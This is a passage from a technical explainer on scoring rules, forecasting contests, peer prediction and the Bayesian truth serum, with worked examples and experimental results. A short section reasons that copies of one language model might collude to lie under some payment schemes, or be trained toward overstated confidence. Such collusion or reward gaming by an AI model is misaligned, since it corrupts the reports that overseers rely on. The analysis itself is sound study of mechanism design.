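*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes 0.9, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first believes has a 20% chance. By reporting slightly more than 0.9, the first would instead win if the event happens, which the first believes has an 80% chance. Exaggerating lowers the first forecaster's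 expected Brier reward by about 0.01 and raises the chance of winning by 0.6, so a prize worth 0.02 on the same scale is enough to make it worthwhile, even for someone who also receives the Brier reward.

The rival can respond in the same way. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) worked out what each forecaster reports when one knows the true probability and the other knows nothing. If the true probability is 30%, the informed forecaster reports 0%, and the uninformed one tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%. The informed forecaster wins 60% of the time and the uninformed one 40%, and neither report reveals the true probability.

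Real contestants do this too. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Monroe and colleagues showed that such tactics can still help in contests with many events, contrary to a common claim, and that a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to understate confidence. Suppose that one outcome of each event has a probability of 90%, that only one forecaster knows which, and that the rivals always report 50%. If the leader honestly reports 90%, they win when the likelier outcome happens in more than 70% of the events. If they report 70%, it need only happen in more than 60%. Understating lowers the leader's expected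 score but makes an upset less likely. The benefit can be very small, since with 32 events the honest report already wins more than 99.9% of the time, but the prize gives the leader no reason to forgo it. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are uncertain enough about each other and the outcomes.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

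Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest cannot be strictly honest if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. If $R_i$ is forecaster i's score on a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score, that forecaster wins with probability

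$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\Bigr)$$

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The bracketed term is Kilgour and Gerchak's payment, so a forecaster maximizes the chance of winning by reporting honestly. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 0.95.

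The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning exceeds 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a contest of ten wins at most 20% of the time. With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This version requires that the events be independent and that forecasters not treat information about one event as evidence about another.

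The lottery removes the incentive to misreport that competition creates, but it doesn't prevent collusion, because it uses Kilgour and Gerchak's payment rule. If two of four contestants believe an event's probability is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and both report 0.5, the chance that one of them wins is three percentage points higher than if they had reported honestly, whether or not the event occurs.

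### Copies of one model

None of these papers studies language models, so what follows about copies of one model is inference. Copies that receive the same prompt should hold roughly the same belief about whether an answer is right. Under the Brier score they then have nothing to average, and collusion gains them nothing. (Without an answer key, even identical copies can gain by agreeing on an empty answer.)

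For such copies, Neyman and Roughgarden's payment rule could be worse than the plain Brier score, because forecasters with identical beliefs earn more under it by lying together. Whether the copies would learn to do this probably depends on how training assigns the reward. Honesty is still the best choice for each copy if it is trained only on its own payment, but lying together earns more if the copies are trained on their total payment.

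Copies with different information, such as agents that have read different documents, can gain by colluding. They need a way to exchange messages before they report, but they don't need side payments if the reward is their total score. They can also pool their evidence, which works better than averaging their beliefs. Suppose two copies start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, so both can honestly report 94%. A reader who thinks the two reports are independent would multiply the odds again and arrive at 99.6%.

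Competition could arise even if forecasters exchange no messages. Suppose a training method samples several confidence statements for the same answer and reinforces only the one with the best Brier score. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the highest stated confidence scores best 80% of the time, so training would push the model toward claiming certainty.

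## Truthful answers without an answer key, 2004 to 2012

Many questions have no outcome that a proper scoring rule could use. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give several examples in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A product's quality may have no objective measure, or only the owners may know how often the product breaks down. The evidence may come too late to motivate anyone. The outcome may also depend on the report, as when a member of an admissions committee can make their own low rating of an applicant come true by vetoing the applicant.

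The payer can still compare reports with one another, because one person's opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose a payer asks many readers whether a summary is fair to its source. Either 80% or 40% of readers think it is, with equal odds. Each reader's opinion, "yes" or "no", is in effect a random draw from that population. All the readers know these figures, but nobody knows which share is correct.

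A "yes" is twice as likely under the 80% share as under the 40% share, so a reader who holds "yes" puts the odds of the higher share at 2 to 1. A "no" is three times as likely under the lower share, so a reader who holds "no" puts the odds of the higher share at 1 to 3. The two readers therefore expect different answers from a randomly chosen peer:

$$\Pr(\text{peer yes}\mid\text{yes}) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.8)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.4)=\tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \Pr(\text{peer yes}\mid\text{no}) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.8)+\tfrac{3}{4}(0.4)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

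### Peer prediction

The obvious payment is a fixed reward for giving the same answer as a peer, but it does not always favor honesty. In this example, a reader who holds "no" thinks the peer is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", so honesty and lying have the same expected reward. With slightly higher shares, lying would earn more. Miller and colleagues use 85% and 45%, and a reader who holds "no" then thinks there is a 54% chance that the peer will say "yes".

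Peer prediction, the method they propose instead, doesn't reward agreement directly. The reader still says only "yes" or "no", and the payer converts the answer into a forecast of what the peer will say: a 2/3 chance of "yes" after a "yes", and 1/2 after a "no". The payer then scores that forecast against the peer's actual answer. If S is a strictly proper scoring rule, a reader who answers a, and whose peer answers b, receives

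$$S\bigl(\Pr(\text{peer yes}\mid a),\; b\bigr)$$

where b counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The table shows the expected reward under the Brier score if the peer is honest.

| Reader's opinion | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.222 | −0.250 |
| "No" | −0.278 | −0.250 |

Honesty is the better choice in both rows. An honest peer's answer is an event the reader can't influence, like rain, so the proper rule works as usual, and the payer submits the forecast the reader believes only if the reader answers honestly. Lying lowers the expected reward by (2/3 − 1/2)², or about 0.028. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone saying "yes", which has higher rewards.

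The argument works whenever different opinions lead to different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They prove that this condition fails only by coincidence. The payer does all the calculations, and the readers have to trust that they are correct.

Forming an opinion takes effort, and the reward for it is small. A reader who skips the summary and says "yes" expects a score of −0.244, while one who reads it and answers honestly expects −0.233. If reading costs the equivalent of one dollar, each unit of score has to be worth more than $90 for reading to be worthwhile. Miller and colleagues point out that the payer can multiply all the scores by a constant, or add a constant to them, without changing the incentive to be honest. Larger multiples can also outweigh an outside interest, such as a friendship with the author of the summary.

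The method is weakest where it converts an answer into a forecast, because the payer has to know what the readers believed before they formed an opinion. Suppose the payer assumes equal odds, but the readers all start out 90% sure that the higher share is the real one. A reader whose honest answer is "no" then expects a "yes" from the peer with probability 0.7. The payer converts an honest "no" into a forecast of 0.5 and a false "yes" into a forecast of 0.67, which is much closer to 0.7. That reader does better by saying "yes". Readers whose honest answer is "yes" also do better by saying it, so everyone gives the same answer and the payer learns nothing from it.

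Miller and colleagues suggest estimating people's starting beliefs from past ratings when there are enough. Otherwise the payer can also ask people for their starting beliefs, preferably before they see the item, because they may unconsciously adjust those beliefs afterwards.

Other private knowledge causes the same problem. An economist on a grant panel who also knows some computer science may predict a computer scientist's rating better than the payer can. The economist may then misreport their own rating to bring the payer's forecast closer to the rating they expect. The suggested remedy here is to ask every panelist for a separate rating from the viewpoint of each discipline.

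### The Bayesian truth serum

In the same year, Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced a mechanism that doesn't require the payer to know the starting beliefs. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) asks each person for their own answer and a forecast of how everyone will answer, and uses the forecasts in place of that knowledge.

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of people who give answer k. Let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for that share, which one gets by averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and converting back. Someone who gives answer k, and forecasts a share $y_j$ for each possible answer j, receives

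$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

The information score is positive if the answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is at most zero, and reaches zero only if the forecast matches the actual shares. The constant α is any positive weight. In a large group, one person's reports hardly affect the averages, so each person can maximize the two scores separately.

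The prediction score is a version of the log score. A reader who holds "yes" doesn't know whether the share of readers who hold "yes" is 80% or 40%, but expects it to be 2/3 on average, so their best forecast is 2/3. The best forecast for a reader who holds "no" is 1/2. If everyone is honest, the information scores in the summary example are as follows.

| | Real share of "yes" is 80% | Real share of "yes" is 40% |
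|---|---|---|
| Group forecast of "yes" (geometric mean) | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Group forecast of "no" (geometric mean) | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Information score for saying "yes" | +0.24 | −0.34 |
| Information score for saying "no" | −0.59 | +0.34 |

A reader whose honest answer is "yes" gives the first column a probability of 2/3, and expects to earn about +0.05 by saying "yes" and about −0.28 by saying "no". A reader whose honest answer is "no" gives that column a probability of 1/4, and expects about −0.19 for saying "yes" and about +0.11 for saying "no". Both expect to earn more by answering honestly, and the payer calculated the payments without using the two possible shares or their odds.

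Both readers expect their own opinion to be more common than the group forecasts, because each counts that opinion as evidence the others lack. A reader who holds "yes" expects 67% of people to say "yes". They also expect the remaining third, who hold "no", to forecast only 50% for "yes", which brings the average forecast down to 61%. A reader who holds "no" expects 50% of people to say "no" and the average forecast for "no" to be 42%. Even a person who knows their opinion is rare can still expect it to be less rare than other people think.

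The general proof shows that the information score is also a log score in disguise. Let ω be the real distribution of opinions and $s_j$ the opinion of another person j. If people's opinions are independent once ω is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(k\mid\omega)}{\Pr(k\mid s_j)} = \ln \Pr(\omega\mid k, s_j) - \ln\Pr(\omega\mid s_j)$$

In a large honest group, the information score is the average of the left side over all the other people. The last term on the right doesn't depend on the answer k. The term before it is the log score of a forecast of ω that combines j's opinion with the reported answer. Since the log score is strictly proper, the expected score is highest when the person reports their real answer. The outcome being forecast is the real distribution ω, which the answers of a large group reveal.

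When α equals 1, the group's scores always add up to zero. In the example, an honest reader then expects a total score of about −0.03 if their answer is "yes" and +0.05 if it is "no", so a payer who wants everyone to take part would have to add a constant.

### A shared starting point and a large group

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind Prelec's theorem: people share a common prior (the same beliefs before they form an opinion), that prior treats everyone alike, their opinions are independent once the real distribution is fixed, and the group is large.

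The payer no longer needs to know the common prior, but everyone still has to share it. Suppose one reader started out 90% sure that the lower share was the real one, while everyone else gave the two shares equal odds. Even if this reader's own opinion is "yes", they still think the lower share is much more likely, so they expect −0.23 for an honest "yes" and +0.17 for a false "no". According to Lehmann, public datasets show that people's starting beliefs often differ widely. It is easy to check for a shared prior using the forecasts, since two people with the same prior and the same opinion should give the same forecast, but Lehmann found no study that reported such a check.

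Small groups cause a different failure. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, describes Prelec's method for finite groups. The method compares each person's answer with the others' answers and forecasts, and adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" so that no share is ever zero. With three readers, each comparison uses only one other person's answer, so the imaginary answers pull the measured share strongly toward 50%.

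If that one person says "yes", the measured share of "yes" is 2/3, exactly what they forecast, and either answer gets a score of zero. If they say "no", the measured share of "no" is 2/3, but they forecast only 1/2, so "no" scores well and "yes" badly. A reader who holds "yes" therefore does better by lying. In the summary example, lying is the better choice in groups of three, four or five, and "yes" becomes the better answer with six readers. The group size needed to make honesty the better choice depends on the prior, which the payer doesn't know, so the payer can't tell whether a given group is large enough.

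### The robust version for three or more people

Witkowski and Parkes solved this for questions with two possible answers. Their mechanism asks for the same two reports but scores person i with the help of two others. It takes the forecast $y_j$ of one person and moves it up if i says "yes" and down if i says "no":

$$y' = y_j \pm \delta, \qquad \delta = \min(y_j,\, 1-y_j)$$

It then scores the adjusted forecast y′ against the answer of a third person, k, using one minus the Brier score. A second payment, calculated the same way from i's own forecast and k's answer, gives i a reason to make that forecast honestly.

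In the summary example, j forecasts 2/3 if j's opinion is "yes", and i's answer moves this forecast to 1 or to 1/3. If j's opinion is "no", the forecast is 1/2, and i's answer moves it to 1 or to 0. Under the Brier score, i does best by picking the forecast closer to what i would believe after learning j's opinion. The last two columns of the table show that belief as a probability that k says "yes".

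| j's opinion | j's forecast | If i holds "yes" | If i holds "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| "No" | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

In each row, j's forecast lies between i's two possible beliefs. An honest answer from i moves the forecast toward i's actual belief and, even if it overshoots, leaves it closer than a lie would. The Brier score always favors the closer of two forecasts in expectation, which the log score doesn't always do, so i does better by being honest whichever opinion j holds. Someone who holds "yes" expects 0.67 from this payment for an honest answer and 0.58 for a lie, and someone who holds "no" expects 0.63 and 0.50.

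The mechanism works for any group of three or more, and every total payment lies between 0 and 2. Its main limit is that it handles only questions with two answers, because the forecast can only move up or down. Lehmann reports that Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to questions with more answers in 2013.

The robust version still assumes a common prior. In a companion paper from 2012, Witkowski and Parkes dropped that assumption too, but their method needs information from each person both before and after they form an opinion. A payer can arrange that for a product review, but not for an opinion poll, because the people polled have already formed their opinions.

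### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The forecasts can also help the payer decide which answer is right. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say "no" also expect most people to say "yes". The actual share of "yes" votes is lower than the average forecast, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

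Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" in a world where Philadelphia is the capital, and 60% in a world where it isn't. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so their forecasts of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% say "yes", which is below the average forecast, even though "yes" has a majority in both worlds. With two possible answers, the method works whenever the right answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong. People's forecasts mix the two figures, so on average they underestimate the vote for the right answer.

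Prelec and colleagues proved that votes and stated confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer, even if every respondent reasons perfectly and there are unlimited respondents. They constructed idealized versions of the Philadelphia question and a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The two versions differ only in respondents' forecasts of how others will vote.

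| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

They then tested the method on 490 two-way judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference could easily be due to chance.

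The method helps most when voters share the same assumption, as they did with the artworks. Professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. Few works are, so they tended to guess low when they didn't recognize one. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time, because voting counts the same cautious assumption once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

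The size of the improvement depends heavily on the questions. On state capitals the method made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote, but each of those questions named the state's largest city, which often isn't the capital. For the general knowledge test, Prelec and colleagues chose questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong about half the time, but the method still made only 14% fewer errors. On 81% of these questions the average forecast was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% in the other studies.

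The economist Aurelien Baillon points out in *Better wisdom from crowds* (Dizikes, 2017), an MIT News article, that if people have no idea what others think and forecast an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. In simulations with randomly generated questions, the majority was right 86% of the time, and only about 40% of studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents found a significant advantage for the surprisingly popular method.

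With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so choosing one requires another calculation and stronger assumptions. Forecasting also becomes harder. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking a list of options. A direct extension would require each person to forecast the share of votes for every possible order, and ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. The paper therefore uses partial votes and forecasts.

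### Honest answers and true answers

The Bayesian truth serum gives people a reason to say what they believe, while the surprisingly popular method is meant to identify the true answer. Both use the same comparison between votes and forecasts, but the answer a person expects to score best under the truth serum can differ from the one the surprisingly popular method selects. In the idealized Philadelphia example, someone who believes the answer is "yes" expects an information score of +0.01 for saying "yes" and −0.55 for saying "no", so they expect to do best by giving their honest answer, even though it is wrong. Because Philadelphia isn't the capital, they actually receive −0.19, while those who say "no" receive +0.62.

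Honest answers can reveal the truth only if someone in the group has the relevant evidence. If everyone learned the same mistake and nobody votes for the right answer, the right answer can't be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can make the best-supported answer wrong, and suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". A question of taste may have no true answer beyond people's preferences, but the truth serum can still reward people for stating those preferences honestly.

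The same distinction applies when a language model judges itself. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward. In its analysis, the distribution behind the model's answers represents the model's belief, which may be wrong.

A method for finding the truth also needs honest reports. Someone who wants a particular answer to win could forecast an artificially low share for it, which makes its actual share look surprisingly high. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people according to their truth serum scores. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) combines finding the truth and rewarding honesty in another way. Some people forecast the group's average belief, and the payer uses a proper scoring rule to reward them based on the actual average. The payer also infers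 the true answer from the reports and scores everyone else's beliefs against it as if it were an observed outcome. Honesty is again an equilibrium, but the scores for those beliefs are only as accurate as the inferred answer.

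## Coordination on empty answers and its remedies, 2009 to 2023

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, but typically not the one that pays best. In the summary example, the payer converts a "yes" into a forecast that a peer will say "yes" with probability 2/3. If all readers agree to always say "yes", each has a Brier loss of (1 − 2/3)², or about 0.11, while honest readers have an average loss of about 0.23. A reader who says "no" while the others say "yes" has a loss of 0.25, so nobody gains by being the only one to break the agreement.

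This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the payer learns nothing about the summary and the readers don't have to read it. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the robust truth serum for small groups has the same weakness. If everyone says "yes" and forecasts that 100% of people will say "yes", everyone receives 2, the mechanism's highest payment.

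### Paying for near-agreement

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why the problem is unavoidable when the payer compares each report with only one other. To make honesty worthwhile, "yes" has to earn more than "no" when the peer says "yes", and "no" has to earn more when the peer says "no". Always saying "yes" and always saying "no" are therefore both equilibria. Honest readers sometimes disagree, and a disagreement earns less than matching the peer would have, so on average they earn less than they would if everyone always gave the answer that pays more when matched.

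One remedy for coordination on empty answers is to compare each report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of those others agree with it. Real products have occasional defects, so honest reports are rarely unanimous, and a payer can treat perfect agreement as suspicious.

Suppose four readers judge the summary. The payer gives $1 for a "no" if exactly two of the other three say "no", and 75 cents for a "yes" if exactly two of the other three say "yes". Contradicting all three earns one cent, and anything else earns nothing. A reader who holds "yes" then expects 26 cents for an honest answer and 21 cents for a lie. A reader who holds "no" expects 35 cents and 24 cents. If all four always say "yes", they earn nothing, and any of them could get a cent by switching. (The two main payments differ because, if they were equal, everyone reporting the opposite of their opinion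 would also be an equilibrium.)

Jurca and Faltings proved that such payments exist for any group of four or more, and that honesty is then the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy. But the payer needs to know the readers' starting beliefs to calculate the payments. Readers who can assign roles can also still collude. If three of them always say "no" and the fourth always says "yes", the three earn $1 each and the fourth earns a cent. Nobody gains by switching alone, and honest readers would earn only about 30 cents each.

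Assigning roles is harder than agreeing on one answer, especially for strangers who don't want to reveal their identities. But no payment rule can stop readers who all collude and can share their earnings, or one person who controls all the accounts, because they will choose whatever reports pay the most.

### Players who learned to ignore their candy

Miller and colleagues had argued that people would probably settle on the honest equilibrium, because they can't easily communicate and many prefer to be honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the game, children visit one of two equally likely types of house. One gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly receives one candy, then claims it was one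 kind or the other, truthfully or not. The instructions made clear that nobody could check the claims.

Groups of three or four players played 20 or 30 rounds without communicating, but could see a summary of the others' past claims. Each player's bonus was their average payment per round. The four-player games used Jurca and Faltings's method to make agreement on a single claim either unstable or low-paying.

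| Payment rule | Honest play earns | Identical claims earn | Games ending in empty agreement | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Three players, both claims pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
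| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer one claim to the other. They settled on claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common candy (55%), and some said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately. The four-player rules prevented agreement on a single claim but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random.

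Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat 90 cents per round, and two thirds of them reported honestly throughout. They concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behavior. The comparison is imperfect because the people on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Honesty also took no effort in this game, whereas a reader has to work to judge a summary. Playing repeatedly with the same partners also makes it easier to coordinate.

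In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction on a live polling platform could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event.

### The truth serum in surveys

The original truth serum gives less reason to coordinate. If everyone says "yes" and forecasts 100% for "yes", the answer is exactly as common as predicted, so the information score is zero. Honest readers in the summary example average about +0.07.

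In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the serum by asking people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to recognize one of those was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. Some participants could earn money according to their truth serum scores, some earned a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize, and some had both incentives. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognize.

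| | Neither incentive | Paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment (117 students) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Recognition of real items hardly fell, so people weren't just answering "no" more often. In the first experiment, participants read that the scoring rewarded honesty but didn't see their scores until the end, so the promise alone could explain the effect. In the second, they saw what each answer earned. Among those with both incentives, claims about invented items fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 questions. A third experiment, with 27 people, didn't explain the payments or ask for honesty, but claims about invented items still became less common as the survey went on. This experiment is the closest of the three to reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from the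 reward alone.

Weaver and Prelec also calculated truth serum scores for the people in the first experiment whose only incentive was to exaggerate. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and admitting ignorance +0.08. Among people whose only incentive was the truth serum, claiming recognition scored −0.99 and admitting ignorance +0.34. The truth serum penalized exaggeration heavily when most people were honest, but slightly rewarded it when many exaggerated.

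Surveys on more sensitive subjects have had mixed results. In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research. The truth serum raised the number who admitted to questionable practices, especially those that respondents considered hard to defend.

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that the truth serum changes answers to questions in psychology and philosophy, such as whether torture is permissible. They divided 706 people into four groups, and those paid by the truth serum did not differ significantly from those on ordinary pay on any of the seven questions. The difference on one question narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.007, with a p-value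 of 0.007006. The study could have missed small effects, and it had no equivalent of the invented items, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown which group was more honest.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, expected the truth serum to make people more willing to agree with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Instead, it lowered agreement among the 877 participants, to an average of about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with about 25 under ordinary pay. People may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted because they knew an algorithm would judge their honesty. Neville and Williams also concede that they may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. Overall, the evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest is strongest where the researchers could recognize a false answer and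 participants could see what each answer earned.

### Subtracting the agreement that happens anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make empty agreement worthless, provided that each person answers several similar questions. Suppose a reader and a peer both judge summary A, only the reader judges summary B, and only the peer judges summary C. The reader receives

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{same answer on A}] \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\text{reader's answer on B} = \text{peer's answer on C}]$$

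where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it isn't. If both always say "yes", the reader gets 1 − 1 = 0. If they answer by tossing coins, even biased ones, they agree as often across different summaries as on the same one, so the average is again zero.

Honest readers earn more than that. If the real share of "yes" is 80% for half of the summaries and 40% for the rest, two honest readers agree 60% of the time on the same summary and 52% of the time across different summaries, so they earn 0.08 on average. A reader who believes the answer is "no" expects the peer to say "no" with probability 0.5 on this summary and 0.4 on other summaries. Saying "no" therefore adds 0.10 to the expected payment, and saying "yes" subtracts 0.10. Under a simple reward for agreement, this reader would have no reason to prefer either answer. The payer doesn't need to know any of these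 probabilities, because the rule uses the answers on other summaries instead.

The payment also rewards effort. Suppose each summary is in fact either fair or unfair, with probabilities h and 1 − h, and two readers independently judge it correctly with probabilities p and q. Each then earns, on average,

$$2\,(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h)$$

If half of the summaries are fair and both readers are right 90% of the time, the average payment is 0.32. A reader who guesses (p = 0.5) earns nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly, though readers earn just as much if they all report the opposite of what they think. If there is any chance that a trusted reader is among those judging each summary, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. Payments become very small when nearly all the summaries are fair,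 because honest readers then agree across different summaries almost as often as on the same one.

With more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact matches can fail. A reader who would give a summary four stars may also expect more five-star ratings from peers than usual. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solved this with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. For each pair of answers i and j, it compares how often they occur together on the same task with how often they would by chance:

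$$\Delta(i,j) = \Pr(i,j) - \Pr(i)\Pr(j)$$

Two answers count as agreeing if Δ is positive, and the payment is again agreement on the same task minus agreement across different tasks. Honest reporters earn the sum of the positive values of Δ. Any other way of reporting earns the sum of a different selection of Δ values, which can't be larger. Constant answers earn the sum of whole rows or columns of Δ, which is always zero.

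Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness, which means that no strategy earns more than honesty and strategies that ignore the task earn strictly less. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) contrasts it with strong truthfulness, where a dishonest strategy can earn as much as honesty only by relabeling the answers consistently. Under the weaker guarantee, a reader who reports every four as a five may earn as much as an honest one. If there are many tasks, the payer can estimate Δ from the reports, though this adds a small error to the guarantee.

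### Why garbling a signal cannot raise the payment

Kong and Schoenebeck gave a more general account, which *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) summarizes. They pay each person the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y}\Pr(x,y)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(x,y)}{\Pr(x)\Pr(y)}$$

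It is zero when the two people's answers are independent, which includes any case where one person always gives the same answer. In the summary example, it is about 0.014 for two honest readers and falls to about 0.005 if one of them changes half of their "no" answers to "yes" at random.

The general reason is a result called the data-processing inequality. Let X be a reader's opinion, X̂ the report they make from it, and Y the peer's report. We can split the information that X and X̂ together carry about Y in two ways:

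$$I(\hat X;Y) + I(X;Y\mid\hat X) \;=\; I(X;Y) + I(\hat X;Y\mid X)$$

The last term is zero, because someone who already knows the reader's opinion learns nothing more about the peer from a report based only on that opinion. The second term on the left can't be negative. Therefore I(X̂;Y) is at most I(X;Y), and distorting an opinion can't raise the payment.

The proof holds even if the peer is dishonest, so honesty is a best choice whatever the others do, and it is strictly better than an empty answer if they are honest. The sum of positive Δ values in the Correlated Agreement mechanism is another measure of dependence that distortion can't raise. Mutual information is harder to use as a payment because the payer has to estimate it from a limited number of tasks.

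### Cheap signals and spot checks

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object that people can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as whether the summary is short, instead of the more demanding one the payer wants. The data-processing argument doesn't cover such reports, because it assumes that a report can only be a distorted version of the reader's opinion.

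Suppose half of the summaries are fair and half are short, and that calling short summaries fair and long ones unfair gives the right answer 60% of the time. If all readers do this, they always agree on the same summary and agree half of the time across different ones, so they score 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Careful readers who are right 90% of the time score only 0.32, despite the extra work. A single careful reader among people who report length scores just 0.08. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because length varies from one summary to the next.

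Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports, chosen at random, against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. The payer rewards agreement with the evaluator on checked reports and pays a fixed amount for the rest, regardless of their content. If a match pays 1 and the evaluator is always right, careful reading raises the expected payment by 0.3 times the probability of a check. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.03, checking slightly more than 10% of reports is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other readers do.

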